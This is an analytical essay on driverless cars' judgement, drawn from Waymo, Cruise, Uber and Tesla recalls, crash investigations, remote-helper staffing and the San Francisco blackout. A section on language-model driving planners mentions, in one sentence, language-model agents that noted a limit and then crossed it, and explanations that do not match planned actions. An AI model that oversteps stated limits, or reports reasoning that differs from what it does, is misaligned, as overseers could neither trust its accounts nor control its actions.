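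Growth can increase the number of new kinds of odd encounter a fleet meets each week, even while the software improves. Suppose that after another million encounters, 600 kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is new has fallen to 0.03 per cent. But if the fleet has grown and now has 20,000 odd encounters a week, it meets six new kinds a week instead of three. Each car meets new kinds less often, but the company has twice as many to deal with and perhaps twice as many in the news. This agrees with Koopman's observation that edge cases become a bigger public problem as companies expand.

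The calculation does not show that surprises cause crashes. A car can avoid a fallen carnival float by detecting a large object in the road and stopping, without identifying the object. If slowing or stopping is good enough for 99 in 100 new kinds of event, three new kinds a week lead to one or two bad outcomes a year. If it is good enough for only half, they lead to 78. The argument for general judgement depends on this fraction, which the Good-Turing estimate can't provide because it counts kinds of event without measuring their consequences.

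Waymo's cars encounter rare events as they occur on public roads, so the company's crash rate over 271 million miles already includes any harm those events caused. Waymo similarly argues that its cars' crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers' if the cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. This is a good reply to the claim that rare events make its taxis more dangerous than human drivers today. It is weaker against worries about events so rare that none occurred in those 271 million miles, or events such as an earthquake that would affect hundreds of cars at once. The crash rate also doesn't show how many difficult cases the cars passed to a person working remotely.

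Koopman agrees that no company can anticipate every case and asks whether one can anticipate enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all. The crash figures suggest that he is too pessimistic about cars that drive on city streets in mild weather with human helpers, at least if the standard is an average driver. But the figures don't test his view of cars that must drive anywhere without help, which are closer to what he has in mind.

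### Driving models that reason in words

Some companies are using language models to try to give cars more of the missing judgement. These models are trained on a large part of the internet, which includes descriptions of parades and road workers that may be missing from driving data. The usual design is a vision-language model, which takes in camera images as well as text, and is trained further to also produce a path for the car to follow.

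Waymo's researchers described an early example, EMMA, in October 2024. They built it on Google's Gemini model and had it write the car's future positions as text. Its planned paths improved by 6.7 per cent when it described the scene and the objects that mattered before planning a path. But EMMA could handle only a few images at a time, did not use the laser sensors that Waymo's taxis carry, and needed a lot of computing power.

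In late 2025 Nvidia published a more practical design, Alpamayo-R1. Its developers labelled driving recordings with each decision and its cause, such as slowing down because a cyclist ahead is about to pull out round a parked van. The model learns to produce such an explanation and then a path. In difficult cases it planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only the path, and in simulation it had fewer close encounters with other road users. In Nvidia's tests on city streets, it responded in 99 milliseconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time, so reasoning in words need not be too slow for traffic.

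A driving model's explanation is useful for safety only if its planned path follows from that explanation. The model could correctly write that a cyclist is about to pull out and still plan to overtake, just as the language-model agents noted a limit and then crossed it. Nvidia's developers tested for this mismatch and had to train the model further to make its explanations and paths agree more often.

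In 2025 Waymo released a set of 4,021 short recordings of events that each make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving, with human ratings of possible responses. A model scores well if its path is close to one that people rated highly. This tests judgement better than ordinary traffic does, but somebody had already found and selected every event in the set, a limitation that is difficult to avoid in tests of rare situations. The recorded events also don't change in response to the model's path, so the test doesn't cover the consequences of a poor first move.

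Language models can also help outside the car. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that use this kind of reasoning to identify rare failures and generative AI to help correct them. The general knowledge then shapes the training, while the car may still drive by a narrower policy. This could make known failures rarer, but it wouldn't help a car that meets a situation the tools haven't covered.

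It is unclear whether any of these designs reduces crashes on real roads. Nvidia's street tests showed that its model could drive in traffic, but comparing injury rates would require millions of miles of driving. Waymo announced in December 2025 that its driving system included a component trained with Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. But Waymo's safety figures combine all versions of its software, so they can't isolate this component's effect. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that deploying the cars safely at scale takes more than better AI (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

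IIHS's crash data end in December 2024, a year before that announcement and only two months after Waymo's researchers described EMMA as an experiment with serious limitations. Waymo's cars therefore probably reached a crash rate 68 per cent below the human rate with little or no help from language-model reasoning.

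## What recalls and investigations show about judgement on the road

Recall filings and accident investigations often show what a driverless car had detected before it hit someone and why it acted as it did. Crash rates can't show this, and they leave out cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe the defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A recall of driverless taxis seldom requires a garage visit, because the company owns the cars and can send them new software or restrict where they drive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body, investigates selected accidents and makes recommendations.

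Most of the recent filings concern Waymo, which has by far the largest driverless fleet in the country. Waymo itself wrote their explanations of what went wrong, but these are specific enough to show what information a car was missing. The missing information varies a good deal from case to case.

### Cars that misjudged their own situation

On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101, a freeway just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo was still testing freeway driving with part of its fleet, and this car was not qualified for it. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where the road had no shoulder. Four vehicles steered round it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth tried to do so, which led to the crash described earlier. A pickup truck fell onto the street below, and two people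 in it complained of back pain.

The car stopped once it was on a freeway, so its software evidently had the information that it shouldn't drive there. The program that chose the route either lacked this information or didn't use it. A simple check before each trip that this particular car was allowed on every planned road would probably have kept it off US 101. Finding a safe place to stop is harder when there is no shoulder. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami described a similar stop, after construction work had led his car to the edge of its permitted area. It braked abruptly and blocked a freeway ramp for 45 minutes, until someone towed it.

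In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, misjudged its own collision in San Francisco. Another vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. After stopping, the car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over instead of staying still. One camera had a view of her legs throughout, but the software didn't keep track of her. The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, which was the wrong goal with a person under it. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after similar collisions.

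Staying still after a collision can also be wrong. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo while it was moving. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 miles per hour, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. He did not break his foot. A human driver could have got out and looked, but a driverless car needs another way to detect that one of its wheels is resting on a person. A rule that only determines whether the car should move after a collision can't provide that information.

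### Losing track of an officer and a pedestrian

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It had recognised an officer's signal to stop, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the traffic cleared, the intersection looked empty and the car drove on, although nobody had waved it through. It hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account of Waymo's filing for recall 26E087, and the shorter Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* is consistent with it.

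Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo found its software did not fully maintain an officer's instruction while its view of the officer was temporarily blocked. Yamin and colleagues' theorem about memory applies here, because no rule based only on the current view could have kept the car waiting.

The car therefore needed to store one item, "stop until released", and a rule for deleting it. The deletion rule is harder to design. A car that always waits for a release will wait indefinitely if the officer leaves while a lorry blocks its view. If it drives on after 30 seconds, it will sometimes disobey an order that still applies. A designer could have it ask a remote human before driving on.

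Waymo started rolling out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It knows of no other collision caused by the fault. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 100 million miles in those six months, so collisions of this kind seem to be rare even without a complete fix. The filing doesn't show how often cars disobeyed an officer without hitting anything.

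Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Waymo to NHTSA that probably describes the same event, although the public version omits the day. A Waymo in Austin stopped where police were directing traffic, then "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection" and slowed for a passenger car that an officer had sent through. That car's front hit the front right of the Waymo, which was travelling at 8 miles per hour. Tow trucks removed both vehicles, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo's narrative doesn't mention that an officer had told its car to stop or that the car had lost sight of him. A reader with only this text could easily blame the other driver.

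Uber's test car had a more basic problem with memory. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. NTSB investigators found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions, but discarded those positions each time the classification changed.

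A program can't detect that someone is moving without her earlier positions. If it records a pedestrian 6 metres to the left of the car's path, and 4.5 metres to the left a second later, it can calculate that she will be in the way in three more seconds. If it discards the first position, it has only the current one, 4.5 metres to the left. The Uber software treated unknown objects without a history of positions as stationary.

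Other decisions made the crash worse. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the employee meant to supervise was watching a video on her phone. The designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. These changes gave the software memory and knowledge about pedestrians that it had lacked, but they didn't require a model of the car itself or anything close to general judgement.

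### Giving way to a school bus at the wrong time

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to having programmed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. There is a good reason for such a rule. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance near the scene, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

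In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. The failure then went as follows:

1. The car detected the school bus and began to give way to it.
2. The new prediction method led the software to conclude that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The rule against obstructing priority vehicles took precedence over the requirement to stay still.
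4. The car drove past the bus while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

The car had detected the bus and had a rule about stopping for it, but it needed the correct priority between two rules. Better cameras or a list of traffic laws would not have been enough. The car also had a kind of self-model, a representation of itself as an obstacle, which was wrong or at least irrelevant. Without any representation of its effect on other vehicles, the car would probably have stayed still. But removing that representation would not be a good solution, because the car that blocks an ambulance needs the same kind of information.

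Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo sent out an update that stopped the software from giving this rule priority over waiting for a school bus. It then recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the update. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. But the Austin school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and Atlanta's schools knew of six more cases. At least eight of the Austin citations therefore had another cause, or Waymo hadn't yet linked them to this fault.

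NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the case that started its investigation, in which a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left round it. This case also seems different from a failure to wait long enough, because a car in that position may need to recognise the bus's signals from an awkward angle.

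The violations continued after the correction. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the incidents NHTSA was reviewing happened after Waymo said all affected cars had the remedy. Not all of them count as failures of the remedy, because in at least one, on 12 January 2026, a remote helper gave the car wrong information. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This suggests an improvement, though schools close for much of the summer, and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

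Austin's school district had proposed a simpler remedy in November 2025, when it asked Waymo to stop operating in the district while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The cars would no longer have had to respond correctly to school buses that were loading or unloading, but families and other customers would have lost the service for part of the day.

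### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The sensors had therefore detected the hazard, but the software made the wrong decision. On faster roads, the software could slow the car for such water without stopping it.

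Predicting whether a vehicle can cross a flood requires the depth and speed of the water as well as the vehicle's height and weight, since a lorry may get through water that would carry a taxi away. Because the software in San Antonio had already identified the danger, it needed no precise prediction, only a rule for choosing between a doubtful crossing and a sudden stop on a fast road, where another vehicle might hit the car from behind.

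The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain to exclude places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent remedy. In May, two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities. The narrower domain could work only if Waymo knew where and when roads might flood, and it evidently didn't know enough about the flood risk in Atlanta.

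Freeway construction caused more persistent trouble. Waymo started offering freeway trips in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

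A program that weighs hazards can favour a closed lane, because that lane may be empty for some distance while the open lanes are full of merging cars. If the program penalises being near other vehicles but not passing between two cones, it will choose the empty lane. A person understands that the lane is empty because workers have closed it, and that they may be standing further along. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead.

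In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and sent them software that recognised construction zones better, gave those zones higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November, but three days later three cars entered a closed construction area. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall, 26E086, covers all 4,488 vehicles and that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

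California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department will lift the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway service in other states, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

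The department also cited an incident in which a Waymo tried to pass the police during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic so workers can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It may have detected each patrol car accurately, but its response didn't fit the purpose of the manoeuvre.

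In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break but slowing down behind the police. Of all these cases, this is perhaps the best support for critics who believe that driving needs general judgement, because he responded well without training in that situation. A simple rule, never to overtake a police car that is weaving with its lights on, would have produced the same behaviour, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break can happen miles from one.

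### Braking for a child and slowing down before she appears

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour, with no passengers. It braked but hit her, and she had minor injuries.

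In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asked whether the car had been cautious enough before the crash. Waymo says that the car slowed to 6 miles per hour before the impact and that a human couldn't have braked as quickly. This is evidence of good reflexes, but it doesn't answer NHTSA's question. It was drop-off time, and a crossing guard and other children were nearby. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 miles per hour, but the car had left a 15-mile-per-hour zone only about 40 feet earlier. The car had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

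A rough calculation suggests that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had approached at 15 miles per hour instead of 17 and braked equally hard from the same place. With constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253. Stopping from 15 takes one proportional to 15², or 225, which is about nine-tenths as far. The calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the speed at impact, assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance, and ignores small changes in timing.

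A careful driver might have slowed down because children tend to get out of cars queuing outside a school. A designer can build in some of this caution without giving the car general knowledge about children. For example, the car could apply the lower speed limit beyond the posted zone at drop-off time, or assume that a person may step out of any gap its sensors can't see into. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it can travel at up to about 17 miles per hour and still stop for someone who appears 5 metres ahead, or about 12 miles per hour if the person appears 3 metres ahead.

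Applying the 3-metre rule beside every parked car would make taxis very slow. Knowledge about schools helps because it shows where caution is most worthwhile. Someone still has to choose the acceptable risk for the car, just as the designers of the car with fading brakes chose its 14-metre limit. In its preliminary report, the NTSB doesn't decide whether the Waymo was going too fast.

### Whether the failures show a need for general judgement

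A driverless car might make the right decision in these cases without general judgement. Most of the missing knowledge can be written in a sentence each: an officer's order lasts until the officer releases you, waiting for a school bus takes priority over getting out of its way, and an empty lane behind cones is closed. This weakens the inference critics can draw from these cases, that driverless cars need general judgement because ordinary drivers use it and would have known what to do.

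Such sentences are easier to write after a failure than to think of beforehand, as Koopman's argument about the long tail would suggest. What happened after each fix is therefore more informative than whether a fix was possible. The table shows when someone next reported a similar failure in a Waymo.

| Failure | Fix in place | Next reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | New software, 17 November 2025 | By 1 December 2025 |
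| Driving into floodwater | Narrower operating domain, 20 April 2026 | By 22 May 2026 |
| Entering a freeway construction zone | New software, 29 June 2026 | Between 1 October and 6 November 2026 |
| Entering a closed freeway lane | Narrower operating domain, 6 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Disobeying an officer who is out of sight | New software, 6 November 2026 | None reported by the end of November 2026 |

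This is a poor record for narrow fixes, although it shows only whether failures recurred, not how often. Waymo's school-bus update may have corrected the fault it was meant to fix but left others. In the case of the officer's signals, less than a month had passed by the end of November, so the lack of another report means little.

The repeated failures do not fit the long-tail argument well. School buses and roadworks are common, and Waymo knew after the first incidents that its cars had trouble with them. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the company had tested its fixes too little or returned to freeways too soon. A critic could reply that construction zones vary endlessly in their cones, signs and vehicles, so a car that learns only the patterns it has seen will keep failing on new ones. The filings don't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to repeat the closures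 from May and November on a test track, then change the cones and vehicles one at a time.

People with general judgement also pass stopped school buses illegally. US transport officials estimated from a 2023 survey of school-bus drivers that this happens more than 43 million times in a school year. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the bus in the Austin case of 12 January, and only one was a Waymo. General judgement therefore does not ensure compliance. But people and driverless cars probably break the rule for different reasons, since many of the people were presumably impatient or distracted. A driverless car could be safer around school buses than human drivers are and still understand less about why a bus has stopped.

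Comparing Waymo's vehicles with human drivers requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle. Twenty illegal passes would mean a failure rate of one in 100 if the fleet had met 2,000 stopped buses, but one in 10,000 if it had met 200,000. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include them.

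The 11 freeway incidents have the same problem. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, or almost 3 million over the 40 days in which the incidents happened, so there was about one incident for every 260,000 trips. But most of those trips probably never came near a closed freeway lane. Waymo had also extended its freeway service to Austin in September, which gave its cars more opportunities to fail. The incident rate therefore doesn't show how well the cars handled closures or whether they were getting better at it.

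Counting incidents can also exaggerate the number of separate problems. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day. Seven human drivers would have made seven separate decisions, but the Waymos all ran the same kind of software and may have revealed only one or two faults. Shared software makes the situation worse for someone working in the closed lane, because the first car's mistake does not make the next car any less likely to repeat it, and a whole fleet may arrive before the company sends out a correction.

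Investigations also show mainly the problems a company has not yet solved. Avride, which supplies driverless cars to Uber in Dallas, had 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas between December 2025 and May 2026, each with a human monitor on duty. NHTSA's investigators watched videos of its cars moving into other vehicles, failing to slow down behind them and hitting stationary objects. A car could avoid these ordinary driving errors without understanding, for example, why an officer is waving. Waymo's recalls involve more problems with interpreting situations and deciding what takes priority, partly because its cars are already good at avoiding collisions.

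Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as well as a matter of rules. When traffic lights fail, for example, drivers wave one another through. Yet he expects companies to solve such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". That would make general judgement unnecessary only if the cars stay safe while some situations remain unsolved. Their low crash rates suggest that they mostly do on city streets. But California decided that people working in closed freeway lanes should not bear the risk while Waymo solves the remaining situations.

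## Remote human helpers and decisions made on others' behalf

A driverless car can request help from a remote person in some unusual situations. This help, called remote assistance, is usually advice but occasionally a command. Koopman thinks driverless taxis might be safe enough if people supply common sense in this way, so the cars' low crash rates may partly reflect human judgement. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote helpers work and how often the cars request help. The companies answered the first question in some detail but refused to answer the second.

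### How a car asks for help

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as an example of what makes one of Aurora's driverless trucks ask for help. In its letter to Markey, the driverless-taxi company Motional describes a typical exchange:

1. The car meets something it finds ambiguous, such as temporary traffic controls at a pick-up area, and stops.
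2. It sends the helper information about its surroundings and a proposed plan.
3. The helper approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage.
4. The car checks its surroundings again and moves only if the path is clear.

Waymo's cars send questions to remote helpers when more context might be useful, even if the software's confidence is high enough to continue. The software keeps working on the question while waiting, and Waymo told Markey that the software usually finds an answer before the helper does. When a helper does answer, the exchange takes seconds on average. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the car is clean. In harder cases, the helper suggests a path around an obstacle, which the car can reject. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

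Tesla gives its helpers more control. The table compares the two companies, using their letters.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers questions and suggests paths | Gives advice, changes the car's path, and nudges it a short way forwards or back |
| Remote driving | None, apart from a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo had used only in training | Direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and limited to 10 mph |
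| Where helpers work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Helpers on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |
| One-way signal delay | About 150 milliseconds within the US, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed |

Signal delay matters more for remote driving than for advice. If the picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return, a car travelling at 10 miles per hour moves about 1.3 metres before it responds to what the operator saw. A car that only receives advice checks its own sensors before it moves, so an old picture does less harm. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticises the wide range of delays across the industry, but this criticism applies more strongly to Tesla, which disclosed no figure, than to companies whose helpers never steer.

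Remote operators have crashed Tesla's cars at least five times, according to a count by Electrek cited in UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. In Austin in July 2025, an operator took over a car that wouldn't move, drove it over a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In Dallas in August 2026, another operator edged a car forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and touched the SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. Signal delay can hardly explain that contact, because at that speed the car moves only 5 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay. The operator may not have been able to judge the gap on a screen.

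These five crashes are among the 36 that Tesla has reported for its robotaxis, a large share given that Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort. But operators take over only when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space, so a driver in the car might also have scraped something. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without knowing how often operators take control.

Helpers also do things a car can't do. After the Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica, a helper in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

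### What the staffing figures show

All seven companies refused to say how often their helpers step in, according to Markey's office. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests would reveal little, because its cars resolve most of them alone. It could meet that objection by publishing both how often its cars request help and how often they use the response. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and 6 per cent by early 2026. This suggests that its software has improved at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show that its cars request less help overall.

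Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. In February, according to Waymo (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty at any given time for some 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. Even if they never paused, each ride could receive less than two minutes of human attention on average, and each mile about 11 seconds. That is too little for people to be secretly driving the cars, but enough for a helper to answer a 20-second question every two miles, so the staffing figures don't show whether human advice is rare or routine.

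Cruise apparently needed far more help than Waymo. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found 1.5 workers per Cruise taxi, with staff stepping in every few kilometres. To keep 70 helpers on duty at all times, Waymo would need roughly 300 people working 40-hour weeks, or one for every ten cars. The two figures may count different jobs, but the difference is large.

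The February figures are also out of date. Between May and November 2026, Waymo added 771 vehicles in Texas alone, while Tesla went from 42 registered autonomous vehicles there to more than 1,500, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Waymo says its cars need remote help less often per mile as the software improves, so it may not need to hire helpers in proportion to its fleet. For Tesla, there isn't an early figure. Its robotaxis in California still have safety drivers, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, so their record wouldn't show how well remote help works without a safety driver in the car.

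### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed on the Waymo's side of the road before the helper answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another driver followed.

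The car did the difficult part well by stopping when other drivers didn't and recognising that it needed help. Its question didn't require general judgement, since anyone who could see the stop arms and knew what they were could have answered it. The human helper answered it wrongly, and the car acted on that answer.

Markey's office cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, but the assurance seems to be mainly about paths that helpers suggest. If a cyclist is in the way, the car has better information than the helper and can reject the path. In Austin the car had asked for a fact it wasn't sure of, so it had no obvious way to check the answer. Its sensors might also have detected no danger in passing the bus if no child was in the road.

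The office also asks whether the helper lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. A missing US licence seems unlikely, because the Waymo helpers who hold local licences are in the Philippines. A picture delayed by a fraction of a second couldn't have hidden stop arms that were out before the helper was asked and after the helper answered. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain the error. Waymo measures its helpers partly by how quickly they handle requests, which could encourage hasty answers, but there is no evidence that it did here.

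The car could have treated the answer as evidence rather than as a final decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it was 90 per cent sure the signals were active, and that helpers give the wrong answer to such questions 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

A one-in-six chance of illegally passing children is high enough that the car should keep waiting and ask a second helper. If that helper independently says "No", the probability falls below half a per cent. To reason like this, the car needs to estimate its own reliability as well as the helper's. Waiting behind a possible school bus until two people agree that it is safe to go would also have worked, and is a much simpler rule.

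### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some cars sent requests for a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests came faster than the helpers could answer, and cars waited in the road. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

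Waymo was slow to disclose how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January, the company spoke of a "small number of instances" of its cars obstructing emergency vehicles. A judge later reprimanded Waymo for withholding the number of stoppages as a trade secret. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the data Waymo gave the commission listed 1,593 stoppages. Just over 800 of its cars had entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stopped for at least two minutes, but that figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars.

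The consequences were serious even without any collisions. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. A city dispatcher who called Waymo's line for emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold.

A simple calculation shows how the helpers could have fallen so far behind. If each request takes two minutes, 70 helpers clear 35 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last one waits nearly half an hour. Both the two minutes and the 1,000 cars are high estimates, because helpers normally answer within seconds and only about 800 cars were in the area over the whole day. At 30 seconds a request, clearing all 1,000 would take about seven minutes.

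A steady stream of requests can cause similar delays. Suppose that 800 of Waymo's 3,000 cars are in the dark area and each asks for help after every ten minutes of driving, while the other 2,200 each ask after every two hours. If all requests join one queue and each takes two minutes to handle, the wait settles at about half an hour. The cars in the dark area then drive for ten minutes and wait for thirty, so they make 20 requests a minute. The rest of the fleet makes about 15, bringing the total to about 35 a minute, which is all the helpers can handle. Cars in other cities wait just as long unless Waymo gives them priority. If the cars in the dark area asked only once an hour, total demand would stay below 35 a minute and no lasting queue would form.

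The usual number of helpers is enough only if cars run into trouble at different times. In a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same trouble at once, and traffic jams make it worse. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some Waymos were blocking other Waymos, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each helper deals with one car at a time and nobody can see the whole jam.

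Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He is right that the company could have foreseen the demand and taken cars off the road sooner. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its helpers' workload and makes fewer taxis available when necessary. But the cars' software also contributed, because it requested confirmation at junctions that it could often have crossed without help.

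### What a car must know to ask for help

A car that asks for help only when it needs it must estimate its own competence. That estimate is a small self-model, and it can be crude. A rule such as "ask at every dark traffic light" needs no such estimate from the car, because the engineers have already judged how well it handles dark lights. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars. Since the blackout, it has revised them to suit a larger fleet and given the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross intersections more decisively.

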